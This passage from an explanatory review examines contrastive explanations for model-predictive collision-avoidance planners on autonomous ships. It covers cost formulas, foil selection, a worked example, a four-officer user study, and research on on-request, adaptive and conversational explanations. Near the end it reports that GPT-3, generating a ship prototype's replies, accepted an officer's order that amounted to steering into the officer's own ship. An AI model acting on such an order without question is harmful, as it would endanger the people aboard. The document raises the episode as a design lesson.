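The larger weakness is the assumption that other ships will hold course and speed. At Chalmers they often did not, because their navigators had their own plans. Participants also predicted these plans wrongly in 42 of 109 cases. In the encounter described at the beginning, a playback would make the turn to port look better than the turn to starboard, because it would leave out the other ship's turn under the head-on rule. A supervisor who compared only the playbacks would prefer the more dangerous manoeuvre, unless they remembered the rule or the system pointed it out.

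## From a planner's costs to an explanation: the 2026 Norwegian method

Unlike AIM, the planner that Jose and colleagues used has published formulas. It scores each candidate manoeuvre as a sum of costs, such as collision risk and departure from the planned course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Their method compares the costs of two manoeuvres, finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage, and puts that advantage into words. The supervisor therefore gets a reason taken from the calculation that selected the manoeuvre, but it is not always the whole reason, or even the decisive one.

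### Fifty-two simulated manoeuvres

The planner goes back to *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016), which proposed simulating a fixed list of simple manoeuvres and choosing the best. Each manoeuvre combines a course offset with an engine command. The 13 offsets run from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15 degrees. The engine can keep its normal power, go slow ahead, stop, or go full astern. One of the 52 combinations, no offset at normal power, is the nominal route.

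For each combination, a mathematical model of the ship predicts the track it would follow if the autopilot kept to that offset and engine command. The model covers steering and propulsion, and can include wind and current. In the basic version, the planner assumes that other ships keep their present course and speed. It scores all 52 outcomes, sends the combination with the best score to the autopilot, and starts again about five seconds later with new sensor data. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

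In the 2016 version, the cost of a candidate is

H = max (C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

The maximum runs over every other ship and every moment in the prediction. C grows with the square of the speed of the two ships relative to each other, since a faster collision does more damage. R is a risk factor. With the exponents that Johansen and colleagues describe as typical, it is

R = (1/t) × (D/d)⁴

where d is the predicted distance between the ships at time t from now, and D is a safety distance. Beyond D, the risk factor is zero. Within it, halving the distance multiplies R by 16, and a danger one minute away counts five times as much as the same danger five minutes away.

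The next term, μ, is 1 if the ship would be breaking the head-on or crossing rule at that moment and 0 if not, and κ is the penalty for breaking it. The planner determines μ by geometry. For example, it treats a meeting as head-on if the other ship is close, nearly ahead, and on a course within 22.5 degrees of the reverse of the ship's own. The penalty applies only if the other ship is also on the starboard side. A ship that has turned to starboard in good time has the other on its port side by then, so it incurs no penalty. The term f rises with departures from the normal course and speed and with changes from the last command, and g is a penalty for running aground.

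Johansen and colleagues made all of these terms penalties rather than outright prohibitions so that the planner could still pick the least bad option when a collision seemed unavoidable.

The planner has also worked outside simulations. Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues ran a version with three speeds instead of four engine commands on Telemetron, an eight-metre boat, in the Trondheimsfjord (*Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*). *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports North Sea trials of a method of the same type, in which the vessel's behaviour was mostly close to what an experienced mariner would expect.

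On Telemetron, the planner planned 300 seconds ahead and used a safety distance of 185.2 metres (a tenth of a nautical mile) plus half the other vessel's length. These settings suit a small, manoeuvrable boat. With the same settings, a cargo ship holding course in the encounter described at the beginning would incur no collision cost, because the 370-metre gap is about twice the safety distance. The settings chosen for a larger ship therefore also determine which encounters lead to a proposal.

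### Seven costs, added together

Jose and colleagues use a later version of this planner, with seven costs.

| Cost | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | Passing too close to another vessel |
| COLREG compliance | Breaking a steering rule |
| Transition | Breaking off a manoeuvre that complies with the COLREGs |
| Speed deviation | A speed different from the one the autopilot would keep |
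| Course deviation | A course different from the one the autopilot would keep |
| Speed change | A speed different from the previous one |
| Course change | A course different from the previous one |

The transition cost is the least obvious. Kufoalor and colleagues explain that it prevents needless switching between manoeuvres. *MPC-based Collision Avoidance Strategy for Existing Marine Vessel Guidance Systems* (2018) also relies on such costs so that the planner can work on different vessels without an accurate model of each one's guidance system.

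The list has no grounding cost because Jose and colleagues left land and shallow water out of their encounters. The method would need an eighth cost, for grounding, to explain a manoeuvre like the port turn that AIM suggested off Halland, where land limited the room to starboard.

Jose and colleagues assume that the total is a plain sum. If S is the traffic situation, τ a manoeuvre's predicted track and f one of the costs, then

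φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

When the total cost is a plain sum, the difference between two totals is exactly the sum of the differences in each cost, and the explanation uses these differences. But the 2016 formula is not quite a plain sum, because it counts collision risk and rule-breaking only for the worst ship at the worst moment.

To take an invented example, a manoeuvre might score 10 for collision risk and 20 for rule-breaking towards ship A, and 25 for collision risk towards ship B. The formula counts the total of 30 for ship A and drops the 25 for ship B. An explanation built from the counted figures would report a collision risk of 10, although the risk towards B is 25. Jose and colleagues do not address this problem. It hardly matters when there is only one other ship, but supervisors have the most trouble when there are several.

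### Choosing the two foils

The explanation method runs after the planner has selected a manoeuvre and does not change that selection. It compares the selected manoeuvre, the fact, with two foils taken from the candidates the planner has already scored.

The first foil is always the nominal route, so the supervisor learns why the ship should act at all. The second is the lowest-cost candidate that has a given trait. The five traits are a port turn, a starboard turn, a lower speed than the fact, a smaller course offset than the fact ("closer to the original route"), and a larger one ("farther from the original route").

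The lowest-cost candidate is the strongest version of the supervisor's idea. If the lowest-cost port turn has a higher cost than the proposed manoeuvre, so does every other port turn on the list.

Jose and colleagues based the traits on how navigators talk about manoeuvres, and discussed them repeatedly with a certified officer. They picked the trait for each encounter by hand, choosing one that a seafarer would probably have in mind. They acknowledge that this was a simplification and that users of other systems often make this choice themselves. On a real ship, nobody would pick the trait in advance, so the supervisor would have to select it or the system would have to infer it.

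### From a cost gap to a sentence

Let τ* be the fact and τ′ the foil. The definition of a contrastive explanation that Jose and colleagues use begins with every cost on which the fact does better:

F_exp = { f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

This set cannot be empty if the fact has the lower total. The method keeps only the cost in the set with the largest gap, f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*). Jose and colleagues limit the explanation to one cost to avoid overloading the supervisor.

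A gap of 56 units of collision cost means nothing to a navigator, so the method replaces the cost with a quantity that navigators use. It expresses collision risk as the CPA distance to the other vessel, and COLREG compliance as a rule number. The other measures are transition behaviour, speed offset and course offset. The program records the measures while scoring the candidates, then inserts the ones it needs into a prewritten text.

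A rule number may be useful even though the supervisor presumably knows what the rule requires, because it shows how the system has classified the encounter. "Rule 15", for example, indicates a crossing. In the AIM trials, a rule number would have exposed the disagreement over whether one ship was overtaking or crossing.

However, equal changes in a measure can change the cost by different amounts. The risk factor includes a fourth power, so reducing a CPA from 0.4 to 0.2 miles adds far more to the cost than reducing it from 0.8 to 0.6, although the supervisor reads a difference of 0.2 miles in both cases.

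### A warning before the turn

Jose and colleagues simulate the encounter in advance, because an explanation that appeared when the ship began to turn would come too late. The program moves the ship and the surrounding traffic ahead by five seconds, reruns the planner on the predicted positions, and repeats, so looking a minute ahead takes 12 steps. It stops when the planner first adds an offset to the autopilot's course or speed, or at a time limit, beyond which the predictions become less reliable. The first offset triggers the explanation, so the supervisor can read it before the ship reaches the decision point.

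The planner may not make the predicted decision. If the other ship alters course first, the planner will react at its next five-second update, and both the proposal and the reason for it may be out of date. A designer would have to decide how often to refresh the text, since text that changed every five seconds would be hard to read.

The trigger also never fires when the system decides to hold course, as it did in some of the Storfjorden encounters. A supervisor may badly want an explanation then. The method could give one by taking the nominal route as the fact and a turn as the foil, but it would need a different trigger.

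The screen shows the explanation next to the information it refers to. On the left, a map shows the proposed track in white, the alternative in orange and the nominal route in faint red. Dots along a track are further apart where the ship would move faster, and other coloured dots mark the predicted positions of the other vessels. A table at the top right gives the course and speed for all three options, with the explanations in tinted boxes beneath the options. A second table, at the bottom right, lists the other vessels and the system's interpretation of them. Jose and colleagues took much of this layout from a layered display that other researchers had tested on navigators.

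### A worked example

The following encounter and its numbers are invented. A cargo ship meets a vessel crossing from its starboard side, so the cargo ship must give way. The planner proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard, which would take the cargo ship behind the other vessel.

| Cost | Starboard turn (fact) | Nominal route | Port turn | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 4 | 60 | 6 | 12 |
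| COLREG compliance | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Course deviation | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Course change | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Speed deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 80 | 38 | 20 |
| CPA (nautical miles) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The transition cost is zero throughout. The CPA distances are consistent with the collision costs under the 2016 formula if the starboard turn gives a CPA distance of 0.50 miles and the closest approach occurs at the same time and relative speed in every case.

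Subtracting the starboard turn's costs from those of each foil gives the gaps.

| Foil | Starboard turn is better on | Starboard turn is worse on | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal route | Collision risk 56, COLREGs 20 | Course deviation 9, course change 3 | 64 |
| Port turn | COLREGs 20, collision risk 2 | Nothing | 22 |
| Slowing down | Collision risk 8, speed deviation 6, speed change 2 | Course deviation 9, course change 3 | 4 |

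The proposed turn and the nominal route differ most in collision risk. The explanation could read, "The proposed turn passes the other vessel at 0.50 miles, compared with 0.25 miles on the original route."

The proposed turn and the port turn differ most in COLREG compliance, so the explanation reads: "The proposed turn complies with Rule 15. A port turn does not." It rightly omits the small difference in CPA, because a supervisor who favoured a port turn would learn little from it.

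The largest difference between the proposed turn and slowing down is again in collision risk, so the explanation reads, "The proposed turn passes the other vessel at 0.50 miles. Slowing down passes at 0.38 miles."

All three sentences are true, short and easy to check against the map. They are not equally good explanations.

### Is the largest gap the reason?

Removing a cost and adding up the rest is one way to test whether that cost decided the outcome. Jose and colleagues do not report such a test, but it is easy to apply to the invented numbers with their formulas.

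Without the COLREG cost, the starboard turn totals 16 and the port turn 18, so the planner would still choose starboard. A supervisor would be wrong to read the explanation as "the system would have turned to port if the rules allowed it". The rules account for most of the port turn's extra cost, but its slightly higher collision risk would have been enough to rule it out.

Without collision risk, the starboard turn totals 12 and slowing down totals 8, so the planner would slow down. Here the explanation does name a cost that the choice depended on. But collision risk was not enough by itself, because it favours the turn by 8 and the turn's disadvantages add up to 12. The planner chooses the turn only because slowing down also carries a penalty for losing speed.

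*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) offers a rule that would catch this. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards, and the paper splits the reward into parts much as the ship planner splits its costs. Its "minimal sufficient explanation" contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, found by adding advantages from the largest down until they do. It also contains the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all those advantages necessary.

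Compared with slowing down, the starboard turn has disadvantages that total 12. Its advantage in collision risk is only 8, but adding its advantage in speed deviation brings the sum to 14, which outweighs the disadvantages. The critical disadvantage is the course deviation of 9, because it alone exceeds the 8 from collision risk. The explanation could read: "The proposed turn passes at 0.50 miles instead of 0.38 and keeps the ship's speed. These advantages outweigh the 30-degree change from the planned course."

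Compared with the nominal route, the starboard turn's advantage in collision risk alone outweighs its disadvantages, 56 to 12, so the rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues gives collision risk as the only reason, as does choosing the largest gap. Compared with the port turn, the starboard turn has no disadvantages, so the minimal set of reasons is empty. A display could show the supervisor that the port turn is no better on any count, which is arguably more informative than a rule number.

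This rule produces a longer text when the choice is close, and a supervisor with a minute left may not want to read it. But a competent supervisor is also most likely to disagree with the planner in these cases.

### How close was it?

The explanations for rejecting the nominal route and for rejecting a slowdown both give a pair of CPA distances. However, the nominal route has five times the cost of the chosen manoeuvre, while slowing down has a cost only a quarter higher. The supervisor cannot tell from the text that the planner nearly chose to slow down.

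If the engineers had set the weight on course deviation 50% higher, the planner would have slowed the ship down instead of turning to starboard, even with nothing changed about the two ships. The cost of course deviation would have been 13.5 instead of 9, bringing the total for the starboard turn to 20.5, more than the total for slowing down.

Such weights are a matter of judgement. Johansen and colleagues call choosing them "critically important" and write that it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations beyond the COLREGs. They tuned their planner to prefer changing course to changing speed when this does not raise the hazard much, and cite Rule 8 in support. Kufoalor and colleagues did the same so that people on other vessels could read the boat's intentions more easily.

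A supervisor who would rather slow down might learn more from hearing about the planner's preference than from a comparison of 0.50 and 0.38 miles. They might also need to hear about it only once, in training.

### What the foil does better

Because the method keeps only the fact's advantages, its explanation does not mention that slowing down would keep the ship on its planned course. The map and table on the screen partly make up for this omission by showing the course of each option, but they do not show how much weight the planner gave to the straighter course.

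Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, include the foil's advantages from the start. They developed explanations for a mobile robot that must balance travel time, the risk of collisions and the nuisance of driving through private areas. Their template states what an alternative would improve and by how much, then what it would make worse, and finally that the improvement is not worth the deterioration.

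For the ship, the template might produce: "Slowing down would keep the ship on its planned course. It would also reduce the CPA from 0.50 to 0.38 miles and the speed from 12 to 6 knots. The straighter course is not worth this." The last sentence is useful because a supervisor can disagree with it. One who knows there are fishing nets to starboard may well think the straighter course is worth it, and now knows what the planner traded away.

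Sukkerd and colleagues also choose alternatives by objective rather than by a trait such as "port turn". For each objective, they look for a plan that does noticeably better on that objective and that no other plan beats all round. If there is no such plan, they explain that the robot's plan is already the best possible on that objective. A ship's display could use this method to suggest a foil to a standby supervisor who has no alternative in mind.

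### The wrong foil

The five traits are broader than their names suggest. "Closer to the original route" means only that the course offset is smaller than the fact's. In the worked example, slowing down qualifies because it has no course offset, and its cost of 20 is much lower than the nominal route's. A supervisor who asked for a smaller turn would therefore receive a comparison with slowing down, unless some gentler turn had a cost below 20.

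"Reduced speed" causes a similar problem, because the filter does not restrict the course. In the head-on encounter described at the beginning, slowing down would not widen the gap between the ships. The lowest-cost candidate at a lower speed would therefore probably be the same starboard turn, made more slowly. The proposed turn has a lower cost than this foil mainly because the ship keeps its speed, so that might be the explanation given. The supervisor wanted to know why the ship should turn instead of slowing down, but this would explain only why it should not slow down during the turn.

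Tighter filters would fix both cases by requiring a "reduced speed" foil to keep the nominal course and a "closer" foil to keep the fact's speed. The problem follows from the constraints that Jose and colleagues publish, though they do not report it. Their screen shows the foil's course and speed, so an attentive supervisor could notice the mismatch.

A translated cost can also mislead. Johansen and colleagues assign a higher cost to a course offset to port than to an equal offset to starboard, to help the ship comply with the rules. If the other vessel is still too far away for the COLREG cost to apply, a 30-degree port turn could be rejected in favour of a 30-degree starboard turn mainly because of its higher course-deviation cost. Translated into course offsets, the explanation would compare 30 degrees with 30 degrees and omit the real reason, which is a rule-based precaution included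 in the course-deviation cost.

### Plans that are not on the list

Jose and colleagues assume that the foil is one of the planner's candidates. This guarantees that the fact scores at least as well as the foil, but it excludes many of the plans navigators make, because each candidate applies one offset from now on. A supervisor may intend to hold course for four minutes and then turn 40 degrees, or to slow down until a ferry has passed and then speed up again. The candidates include neither plan. They also leave out making the proposed turn a few minutes later, although the AIM trials showed that navigators and a system can differ on timing alone. The officers who tried Jose and colleagues' method suggested alternatives with other CPA distances and times.

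Allowing one planned change of manoeuvre during the prediction could lengthen the list to 52², or 2,704, combinations, by Johansen and colleagues' count. *Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control with Different Numbers of Decision Steps* (2022) compared planners with one and several steps and found that the extra steps brought only minor improvements, in very few encounters. Better avoidance is therefore a weak reason to add steps. But showing a sequence of steps can improve situation awareness, according to the same study. A supervisor who thinks in sequences would also have more foils to choose from.

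Another solution is to let the supervisor enter a plan and have the system score it. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for teams of robots. A user asks why a robot is not doing a certain task, and the system builds a complete alternative plan in which that robot does the task. It then either explains why this plan is impossible or lists the important differences between the two plans. The list includes every change in which robot does which task and every timing difference above a threshold, rather than only the single largest difference.

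The ship planner could score a supervisor's plan in the same way, since it already has a simulator and a cost function, but entering the plan would take time. A plan from outside the list can also score better than the fact. There may then be nothing to justify, and the useful answer is that the supervisor's manoeuvre is better by the planner's own measure. This would give the supervisor a good reason to take over.

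### Rules without a price

A planner can treat the rules as constraints instead of costs. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that first removes every velocity that would lead to a collision, break the rules, or exceed the ship's maximum speed. It uses the COLREGs to determine which side of each vessel the ship should pass on, and excludes the other side. It then chooses the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would otherwise have kept. If none remain, the ship slows to a stop.

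The only cost left is the departure from that preferred velocity, so a comparison of costs can now favour a manoeuvre that the rules exclude. Suppose a ship at 12 knots could clear another vessel with a 10-degree turn to port, which the rules exclude, or a 30-degree turn to starboard. The port turn changes the ship's velocity by about 2.1 knots and the starboard turn by about 6.2, so the foil (the port turn) has a lower cost than the fact (the starboard turn).

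Jose and colleagues' method would find no cost on which the starboard turn does better, so it would have nothing to report. An explanation for Patil and colleagues' planner has to name the constraint that ruled out the port turn. This is simpler in some ways, because there is no trade-off to describe. Schneider and colleagues already handle this case by first checking whether the foil is possible.

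### A faithful account of wrong data

In their simulations, Jose and colleagues assume that the system knows the other vessels' positions perfectly, but real sensors are less reliable. During one of the Telemetron runs, the radar tracking produced two tracks for a single tugboat, Munkholmen II. The shorter track lay in the boat's path and looked like a serious hazard, while the longer one led well away from it. When the shorter track ended, the tug appeared from the longer one to be crossing ahead. The planner reacted only slightly, because Kufoalor and colleagues had designed it to withstand false and lost tracks. Position reports from the ships' own transmitters were also sometimes inaccurate, possibly because of signal delays.

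An explanation generated during this run could have given the supervisor a CPA for a vessel that did not exist. It would still have described the planner's reasoning faithfully, because the planner treated the tug as two obstacles.

Predictions can be wrong in the same way. Johansen and colleagues warn that assuming straight tracks is sometimes "potentially dangerous". As a safeguard, they also score candidates against slightly different predictions, with the other ship 1 metre per second faster or slower, or 3 degrees to either side. If a display reports the CPA from the worst of these predictions, that figure will differ from the CPA on the supervisor's radar even when nothing is wrong, so the text would have to make clear which one it uses.

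A number can still help a supervisor find an error. Schneider and colleagues recognise that the people who set up the robots' task may have entered something incorrectly, and they intend their explanations to help users spot mistakes. At sea, a supervisor who reads that the original route passes a vessel at 0.25 miles can look for that vessel on the radar or through the window. This works only if the supervisor has time to check a source that does not share the system's error.

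## What four deck officers made of contrastive explanations

Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck certificates, which masters and chief mates need. The officers said the explanations helped them understand the system, and they liked having an alternative to compare with the proposed manoeuvre. The study could not show whether the explanations helped them decide when to accept a proposal.

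### Four recorded encounters

Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers told the officer what the experiment was for, introduced the idea of a contrastive explanation, and went through a picture of the screen. The officer then acted as a supervisor and watched four videos of simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions. Each video began some time before the planned manoeuvre. The officers could pause and rewind, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was urgent. The officers wrote on paper whether they accepted or declined the proposal.

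Two of the four encounters involved one other vessel, which came head-on in one case and crossed the ship's path in the other. The remaining two encounters involved two other vessels each. Both came head-on in one, while in the other both were crossing, and the ship had to give way to one and stand on for the other. All the other vessels moved in straight lines and never took avoiding action.

The simulated ship was a copy of Telemetron, the boat from the Trondheimsfjord trials, which is eight metres long and three metres wide and can reach 34 knots. Such a boat can switch from a poor manoeuvre to another much sooner than a loaded cargo ship can, so the officers were judging proposals with less at stake than most that a supervisor would face.

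The simulated system had the exact positions of the other vessels, so the officers never saw a proposal based on a false radar track. The study therefore cannot show whether a clear explanation would have helped them spot a false track or made them more likely to believe it.

### What they decided

| Trial | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Officer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
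| 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Decline | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| 4 | Accept | Decline | Accept | Accept |

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in trial 3, the head-on encounter with two vessels. Officer 2 made the fourth in trial 4, presumably the crossing encounter with two vessels. Jose and colleagues do not give the officer's reason.

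In trial 3, the three officers who declined wanted to contact the other vessels and then make a different manoeuvre, one that breaks a COLREG rule. The screen showed a manoeuvre of this kind as the alternative, along with the case against it, but the officers still preferred it. The researchers had picked that foil by hand and had evidently guessed well what a navigator would have in mind.

The officers probably understood the explanation but had a different foil in mind, a manoeuvre made after an agreement with the other vessels, while the planner had scored one made without an agreement. Breaking the head-on rule usually means turning to port, which is much less dangerous if the other vessels have agreed to pass right side to right side. The planner has no way to detect such an agreement, so it adds the same penalty for breaking the rule either way.

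The officers may still have been wrong, since ships with time to reach an agreement are probably not in the immediate danger that excuses departing from the rules. A radio call can also go wrong. But real ships on the Storfjorden ferry route departed from the rules too, so a supervisor who planned to do so would not be unusual.

One officer said the alternative had made it easier to accept the proposal in trial 3. This must have been officer 4, the only one who accepted it. The same comparison did not persuade the other three. That split is reasonable if the explanation is meant to inform a decision rather than to win consent.

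### What the ratings can support

After the four trials, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), with 5 for a neutral or uncertain answer. The questions covered

- how useful the explanations were for supervising the system;
- how useful they were for understanding its reasoning;
- how useful it was to see an alternative as well as the original route;
- whether the explanations held enough information for a decision;
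- how they affected the officer's ability to react quickly;
- the officer's overall preference for or against them.

The officers rated the explanations well for supervision, understanding and overall preference, and valued the alternative. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Jose and colleagues interpret the answers about quick reactions as a sign of extra workload.

The study examined whether experienced seafarers find contrastive explanations helpful for understanding the system's objectives, and these four said they did. Nobody checked their understanding by asking them to explain why the planner had rejected the alternative or to predict what it would do in a new encounter. In the Storfjorden trials, how well navigators thought they understood the system was not clearly related to how well they judged its proposals.

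Showing an alternative has similar support. But the screen always drew the alternative track on the map with the written explanation beside it, so the officers may have valued the track, the text or both. The track is quicker to take in, and if it accounted for most of the benefit, a designer could leave out the text in many encounters.

Jose and colleagues also wanted to know whether explanations make officers better at deciding which manoeuvres to accept, but they leave this to further work. They ran no trials without explanations for comparison. They also had no standard for a right decision, so they could not tell whether officer 2 was wise or overcautious in trial 4. The officers could stop the video, so the trials did not reproduce the pressure of a real alert.

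The small number of officers would have been a problem even with a better design. Suppose each officer had judged some encounters with explanations and some without, and all four had done better with explanations. Chance alone would produce this result one time in 16 if explanations made no difference and there were no ties.

Jose and colleagues acknowledge a possible novelty effect, in which people rate something highly because it is new. The officers had also just heard what the researchers were testing, which may have made their ratings more generous. Madsen and colleagues found with a layered display that people can like a display that does not help them in every way. The 2026 paper's conclusion that the study "demonstrated" an effective way to support supervision is therefore too strong. Its abstract uses more careful wording, that the study "suggests" the explanations support understanding.

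Two of its authors, Madsen and Brandsæter, had already worked on the Storfjorden trials, which were timed and included deliberately poor proposals and a panel of experts, but no explanations. Repeating those trials with explanations in half of the runs could show whether explanations affect decisions.

### Do explanations slow a supervisor down?

According to the paper's conclusion, explanations are highly valuable with several vessels but can add to the workload in simpler encounters. The evidence for this difference is thin. It comes from the remarks of two officers, one who found the track clear enough in the first trial and one who thought explanations could shorten reaction times with several ships. The officers did not give separate ratings for simple and complex encounters, and the researchers did not measure workload or how long decisions took.

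Both remarks are plausible, and the Storfjorden navigators also had more trouble when several ships were involved. But the second officer was predicting an effect that nobody had measured. An explanation takes time to read and may save the supervisor time working out the system's plan. The study does not show whether the time saved exceeds the reading time in any of the four encounters.

The officers' uncertainty about whether they had enough information may also have had little to do with the explanations. Jose and colleagues suggest that the officers missed the usual bridge tools, such as a full electronic chart, radar plotting and a camera view. An officer who cannot check the traffic independently has good reason to hesitate, even when the explanation is good.

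### Which alternatives, and who should pick them

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One suggested that the system offer a first alternative, which the supervisor could replace. This seems the best compromise for someone with a minute left. A supervisor whose plan matches the first alternative doesn't have to enter anything, and one who has no plan gets something to compare the proposal with. Only a supervisor with a different plan has to spend time choosing, and that supervisor is also the most likely to benefit from it.

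A menu would take longer because the supervisor would have to read the options, find the one closest to their plan and then read the answer while the other ships kept moving. Jose and colleagues suggest a list suited to the encounter and warn that designers should monitor its effect on the supervisor's ability to react.

The officers also asked for alternatives with different CPA distances and TCPAs. A supervisor who thinks half a mile is too close does not much care whether the ship turns to port or to starboard to pass further off. Alternatives with different CPA distances would be easy to add, because the program already records the CPA for every candidate it scores. It could find the lowest-cost candidate that passes, say, a quarter of a mile further off, and explain how much further from the planned course that manoeuvre would take the ship. This would directly address the most likely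 disagreement between two competent navigators, which is about how close a ship can safely pass.

One officer saw no need for alternatives that reduce speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other unless they must. In another Norwegian study, the master's thesis *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, Hodne and Skåden (2022) presented ship officers with an autonomous vessel on a collision course in poor visibility. At least four of these officers said they would slow down, two of them as their first reaction or most natural action. The visibility may explain the difference, since the COLREGs have a separate rule for ships that cannot see each other. If a designer removed speed reductions on the one officer's advice, other officers would lose an option they would want in poor visibility.

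Another officer expected the explanations to be more valuable on large ships that respond slowly, because each choice has greater consequences. But navigators on such ships have to act earlier, so the comparison would rely on longer and less reliable predictions.

### Explanations on request

The officers disagreed about when an explanation should appear. Jose and colleagues conclude that it may be best to show one only when the supervisor asks for it. The request need only take a click, but the supervisor must first notice that an explanation would help, and getting their bearings has already used some of the available time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. If the same were true of a supervisor ashore, a one-minute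 warning would leave 33 seconds for everything else.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested on-request explanations in two experiments with 161 students. For each mission, students had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, within 24 seconds in one experiment and 30 in the other. A computer recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the computer gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed display also showed which vehicle the computer rated better on each of these and how it had calculated the scores.

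The detailed display was close to a contrastive explanation, with the recommended vehicle as the fact and the other as the foil. It was fuller than the explanation Jose and colleagues give, because it included the points on which the foil did better. If the computer had overlooked something, such as rain on the route, the symbol for it was missing, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the display with the map.

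When the students could choose whether to see the detailed display, they asked for it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. About a fifth of them never asked for it. In the first experiment, the students tended to ask for it on missions they had already rated as harder, which is when explanations on request are meant to be used.

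But the students' decisions were no more accurate overall than with a fixed display, whether basic or detailed. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the sound recommendations when they could ask for detail and 88% with the basic display. They did not reject more of the bad ones in either experiment. Asking did not measurably slow them down. In the first experiment, their workload was higher than with fixed displays, possibly because they had to decide each time whether to ask. Tatasciore and colleagues did not find this increase in the second experiment.

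An earlier experiment had given a more favourable result. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared people who could request information with people who had to step through it all in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, those who could choose asked for detail on 68% of trials, decided faster, and were about as accurate. But stepping through every screen is slow, so this does not show that requesting information is quicker than reading a single sentence already displayed beside the map.

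Trained officers might use requests better than students do. But people make a request only when they have doubts, and the two Storfjorden navigators who unknowingly came too close to another ship had none, so they probably would not have asked.

### Letting the system decide when to explain

A system could instead judge when the supervisor needs an explanation, an approach researchers call adaptive transparency. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, by Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, analyses 14 empirical papers and finds that the emphasis has moved from showing a lot of information all the time towards adapting it to the person. This shows what researchers now favour, but not whether navigators supervise better with such a system. The paper describes the results on transparency in general as mixed.

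Zhang and colleagues propose a version for autonomous ships, as a framework rather than a tested display. Their system would estimate the operator's state in real time and adjust what it explains and when, to avoid overload and make takeovers more timely. They collect measures that could help estimate that state, from behaviour to recordings of brain activity.

A simpler version could ignore the operator and show an explanation whenever more than one vessel affected the manoeuvre, or whenever the best alternative scored almost as well as the proposal. The planner already has the information for both triggers. The officers' comments favour the first.

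Either version would save the supervisor from having to ask, but it might fail to show an explanation when one is needed. A supervisor who had learned that explanations appear only in difficult encounters might then assume the encounter was easy and check less carefully. An explanation that appeared halfway through the minute would also distract the supervisor from reading the radar. It would be safer to show explanations at a fixed moment, such as the alert, and adapt only the amount of detail.

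### Asking in ordinary language

Jose and colleagues also suggest a conversational system that would let a supervisor ask about possible manoeuvres in depth. This would solve the problem of menus that do not contain the supervisor's plan. For example, the supervisor could ask "Why not pass ahead of the ferry and turn afterwards?", which is hard to express as one of five traits.

They cite *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024), which describes a prototype tested in a ship simulator. The prototype had a different purpose, which was to answer questions from other ships and shore stations about an autonomous ship's status and intentions so that the ship's operators would have less radio work. It gave coherent answers, but the results indicated that it was less trustworthy than a human officer. Some answers were wrong because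 it had no connection to an autonomy system. Its speech also lacked human intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate.

The sessions in Hodne and Skåden's thesis show how slow such a conversation can be. Their earlier prototype used GPT-3, a language model now long out of date. One officer asked several times why the autonomous ship had changed course, and each time the prototype answered that the ship was avoiding a collision. The officer understood the turn only after asking about the destination and learning that the ship was heading west to Rotterdam, and complained that this had taken too long. The repeated answer was true, but it would have fitted almost any turn. The officer needed to know why the ship was turning west rather than continuing as before.

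Other officers had trouble with numbers. When one asked for a passing distance of 0.3 nautical miles, the speech recognition transcribed it as 70.3, and the ship confirmed that it would maintain that distance. Two officers disliked having to type. One called it stressful in an urgent situation, and the other said it would take attention away from the traffic. At 40 words a minute, the ten-word question about the ferry takes 15 seconds to type, which is a quarter of a one-minute warning. Speaking it takes about four seconds, but the supervisor then has to check that the system transcribed it correctly.

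Current language models would probably avoid the circular answers, and speech recognition has improved. But without access to the planner's costs, a better model would still have to guess the reason for a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues' method could supply those costs once the language model had identified which alternative the supervisor meant. A supervisor with a minute left would still have time for only one or two questions. A long exchange would fit better in training or in a review after the voyage.

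An interface also has to distinguish questions from orders. One of Hodne and Skåden's officers told the autonomous ship to take a new course at full speed, and GPT-3, which generated the ship's replies, accepted the order. The officer laughed and said that this amounted to telling it to crash into the officer's own ship. GPT-3 was not steering anything, but a supervisor who asks "what if we turned to port?" must be sure that the question will not make the ship turn.

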